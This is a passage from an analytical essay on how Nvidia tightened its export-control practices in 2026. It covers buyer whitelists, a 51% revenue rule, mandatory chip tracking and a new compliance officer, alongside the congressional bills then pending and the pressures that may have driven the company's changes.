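Nvidia began changing its sales practices months before Huang resigned. In July 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that the company had drawn up a "white list" of approved Asian buyers after tougher checks in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan. More than half of its previous customers failed the first review, particularly neoclouds, though they could reapply. According to The Standard's *Nvidia halves Asia buyer list in China chip crackdown, FT reports*, Nvidia's staff visited data centres, verified contracts and interviewed the people using the chips, under Commerce Department oversight. Reuters could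 not immediately verify the report.

The government needed this work because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has too few people to do it. Nvidia's losses depended on whether it could sell the same chips to someone else, which it probably could while demand was strong.

The next step was the 51% rule, which allowed a cloud company to sign new deals only if it earned at least 51% of its revenue from customers outside China. Existing contracts could continue. Some reports date the rule to November, but the *Financial Times*, as relayed by TechRadar, reports that Nvidia's sales staff had been telling cloud companies about it since the summer, though only verbally.

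CNBC described the limit differently, as a ban on selling to companies that rented more than half of their chips to Chinese customers. A company could pass the revenue test and still break this version of the rule. Suppose a cloud company rents 6,000 chips to Chinese customers at $2 an hour and 4,000 to others at $3.20. It earns $12,000 an hour from the first group and $12,800 from the second, so almost 52% of its revenue comes from non-Chinese customers, although Chinese customers rent 60% of its chips. The rule's wording isn't public, so outsiders can't check compliance, and Nvidia can change the rule without telling anyone.

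Both versions were much looser than the government's rule. A data centre with 10,000 H100s could have rented 4,900 of them to Chinese companies, more than six times the number at which the November rule requires a licence.

After BIS announced that rule on 16 November, the companies that sell Nvidia's chips told neoclouds to drop Chinese customers altogether if they wanted more chips, according to a CNBC report that Singh relays in *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against serving Chinese firms*. The rule lets data centres serve Chinese companies below the threshold without a licence, so the sellers seem to have gone further than the law required. Some were also looking for new buyers for chips they had meant for data centres with Chinese customers. Nvidia itself stopped shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, according to Tom's Hardware.

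Nvidia changed its tracking requirements in two stages. By 6 November it was requiring new cloud companies ("neoclouds") in Southeast Asia to join Fleet Intelligence to get official partner status, which brings preferred access to chips. On 30 November, the day before Huang was due to testify to House members in private, it announced that all neoclouds outside the United States would have to use the software. Mint's *Nvidia announces expanded national security, export control compliance programs* quotes the company as saying that customers would use the software to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits.

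Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data centre chips so far. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what happens to a customer that doesn't comply. The obvious penalty would be to refuse to sell that customer more chips.

The prosecutions suggest where the requirement would fall short. The Gatekeeper network allegedly bought chips by claiming they were for American customers, among others, and a rule for foreign neoclouds would not have covered the chips supposedly for American customers. Software also can't report on a chip that is still in its box, as many of Megaspeed's were. Nvidia said it would continue to inspect customers' sites after delivery, which could help if customers let it open the boxes.

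Nvidia also created the post of chief compliance officer. Its board had already set up a committee to oversee national security and export controls. The company needed to settle who was in charge of compliance, because Teter had told House members that he was not, although Huang had described him as responsible for it.

Reuters reported that Nvidia first planned for the new officer to report through the board's committee. Under the final plan, the officer reports to both Huang and the board. Singh's *Nvidia is hiring compliance team as Huang prepares to face US lawmakers* quotes John Busenbark, a management professor at the University of Notre Dame, who expects the job to be "more ceremonial than substantive". Busenbark may be too pessimistic, but an officer who might have to stop a sale that the chief executive wants would be safer if the board alone had the power to dismiss them.

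### The bills in the defence package

The GAIN AI Act never became law, but Banks's next bill has done better. The AI Overwatch Act, which he sponsors with Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren, would stop Nvidia and other chipmakers from selling Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, to China for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress a larger role in reviewing changes to export rules and includes provisions against remote access. The White House added some of those provisions, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, although Trump had not endorsed the bill.

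Congress usually passes such measures by attaching them to the annual defence bill. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the House passed its version on 22 July 2026, while the Senate was deadlocked over other matters. The Senate's version came to include the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act, which concerns chipmaking equipment.

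On 3 December, shortly before he opened the hearing with Huang, Tim Scott, the Senate Banking Committee's chairman, approved all three measures for the final package. Eastland reports that this was the last approval they needed from congressional leaders. As of 4 December, the package still needed votes in both chambers and Trump's signature. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the measures will probably become law, but a late change is still possible.

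In its final form, the Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence might fit that description. If the system is in use before officials write the detailed requirement, Nvidia will be well placed to argue that it is enough.

The Remote Access Security Act, a separate bill to give BIS clear authority over rented computing, passed the House in January 2026 but stalled in the Senate. Nvidia said in July that the bill could have "a material impact on our business", according to The Standard, and later warned customers that the bill could expose them to legal action. On 30 November, the company said it supported legislation to give the November rule explicit legal authority, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang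 faces lawmakers*. By then, the rule had already imposed much of the cost that Nvidia had feared from the bill.

### Nvidia's case for selling to China

Nvidia's main argument against the controls is that they strengthen its Chinese rivals. A Chinese company that can't buy American chips has to buy domestic ones, which funds the development of better domestic chips. Its engineers also write software for those chips, so the company becomes less likely to return to Nvidia even if the controls end. Huang told senators in December 2025 that restrictions would only benefit companies such as Huawei.

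Some evidence supports him. That same week, shares in Moore Threads, a Chinese chip designer founded by a former Nvidia executive, rose about 500% on their first day of trading. The company had raised 8 billion yuan ($1.13 billion). Shares in Cambricon, another Chinese designer, had risen 144% in a year. Share prices show what investors expect rather than how good the chips are, but investors' money lets these companies hire engineers and buy manufacturing capacity.

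The strongest evidence is that when Washington relented in May 2026 and approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, Beijing told them not to buy. *Exportstreit trifft NVIDIA* (finanzen.at, 2026) summarises a commentary by Mark MacCarthy of the Brookings Institution, who argues that China no longer trusted the United States after several policy reversals, and that the United States has already lost the Chinese market.

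This supports Nvidia's claim that controls encourage China to supply itself, but it weakens the case for the company's proposed remedy, because China refused the better chips. Beijing wanted a domestic industry for its own reasons and would probably have supported one without American controls, though perhaps more slowly.

The price of smuggled chips also counts against the claim that controls achieve nothing. Buyers in China would be unlikely to pay more than four times the international price for a rack of B300s if domestic chips worked as well. So the controls may slow Chinese AI developers now and strengthen Chinese chipmakers later. Sources on each side mostly measure only one of these effects. Nvidia's large financial interest in the question doesn't make its argument wrong.

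### What moved the company

Four pressures could explain Nvidia's change: the threat of new laws, the criminal investigations, the scandal around its chief executive, and the loss of its Chinese sales. The dates rule out some simple explanations.

| Nvidia's step | Date | Pressures already present | Pressures that came later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ban on sales to Megaspeed | June 2025 | Commerce's request for sales records | Smuggling prosecutions, scandal |
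| Optional tracking software | Announced December 2025 | Chip Security Act proposed | March 2026 indictment, scandal |
| Cut in approved Asian buyers | By July 2026 | March indictment, BIS guidance in May, Beijing's refusal of H200s | Scandal, November rule |
| 51% rule | Summer 2026 | The same, and the House vote on remote access | Scandal, November rule |
| Tracking for new partners in Southeast Asia | By 6 November 2026 | The same, and press questions about Megaspeed | Huang's resignation, November rule |
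| Tracking for all foreign neoclouds, support for limits set by Congress | 30 November 2026 | All four | Public hearing on 3 December |

The scandal may explain why Nvidia extended tracking within a month from new partners in one region to neoclouds everywhere outside the United States, and why it announced this a day before Huang's first testimony. It can't explain anything the company did before the autumn of 2026. Investors were also uneasy, and S&P Global Ratings warned that it might lower Nvidia's credit rating, citing export controls, the diversion allegations and uncertainty about who would succeed Huang.

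An investigation is the best explanation for the Megaspeed ban, since the ban came a month after Commerce asked for the records. Huang's account, that Megaspeed obstructed Nvidia's inspections, could also be true, because the government's request may have prompted Nvidia to inspect more carefully. The Justice Department has since subpoenaed Nvidia, and some of the subpoenas were months old by December 2026. A person familiar with the matter told NPR that investigators did not regard the company as a target, according to WKYU.

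The threat of legislation could explain what Nvidia's later steps covered. The 51% rule dealt with remote access, which the House had voted to regulate, and mandatory tracking resembled what the Chip Security Act would require. On 3 December Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a pro-regulation advocacy group, put the chance that at least a couple of the bills would pass as high as 65%, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*. In Segerson and Miceli's model, a company facing those odds would voluntarily spend up to 65% of what the law would cost it. But Congress had been considering the Chip Security Act since May 2025, and Nvidia did not make tracking compulsory for anyone until November 2026. The bill's existence was evidently not enough to make Nvidia require tracking, though a rising chance of its passing may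 have been.

Falling sales in China would have left Nvidia with less revenue to lose by making concessions. By August 2026 its revenue from Chinese data centres was near zero, and in November it said that it had stopped selling H200s there. It still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October. But according to Senator Mike Rounds, Nvidia was not selling chips in China in December 2025 either, and it was lobbying hard at the time. In 2026 it may have lost hope of returning to the market. Once Beijing had refused the H200, a law against selling China better chips would have cost Nvidia little expected revenue.

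One case can't separate these explanations, because the pressures affected each other. The Megaspeed investigation made the scandal a matter of national security, the scandal made the bills more likely to pass, and the expectation of stricter laws gave Nvidia less reason to hope for Chinese sales. By 30 November all four pressures were pushing the company in the same direction. Nvidia also had several reasons to present its decisions as voluntary, and its public statements can't show which pressure its managers were discussing when they made those decisions.

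Comparing Nvidia with AMD would help show why Nvidia tightened its checks on Asian buyers. AMD sells AI chips under the same export rules, faces the same bills and joined the same 15% deal, but it had no Megaspeed scandal. If AMD tightened its checks in the same months, the law and the Chinese market would look like the more important causes. If AMD changed little, the investigation and the scandal would look more important. Nvidia's board minutes and the dates on its internal instructions to sales staff would be even better evidence, and Congress has the power to demand them.
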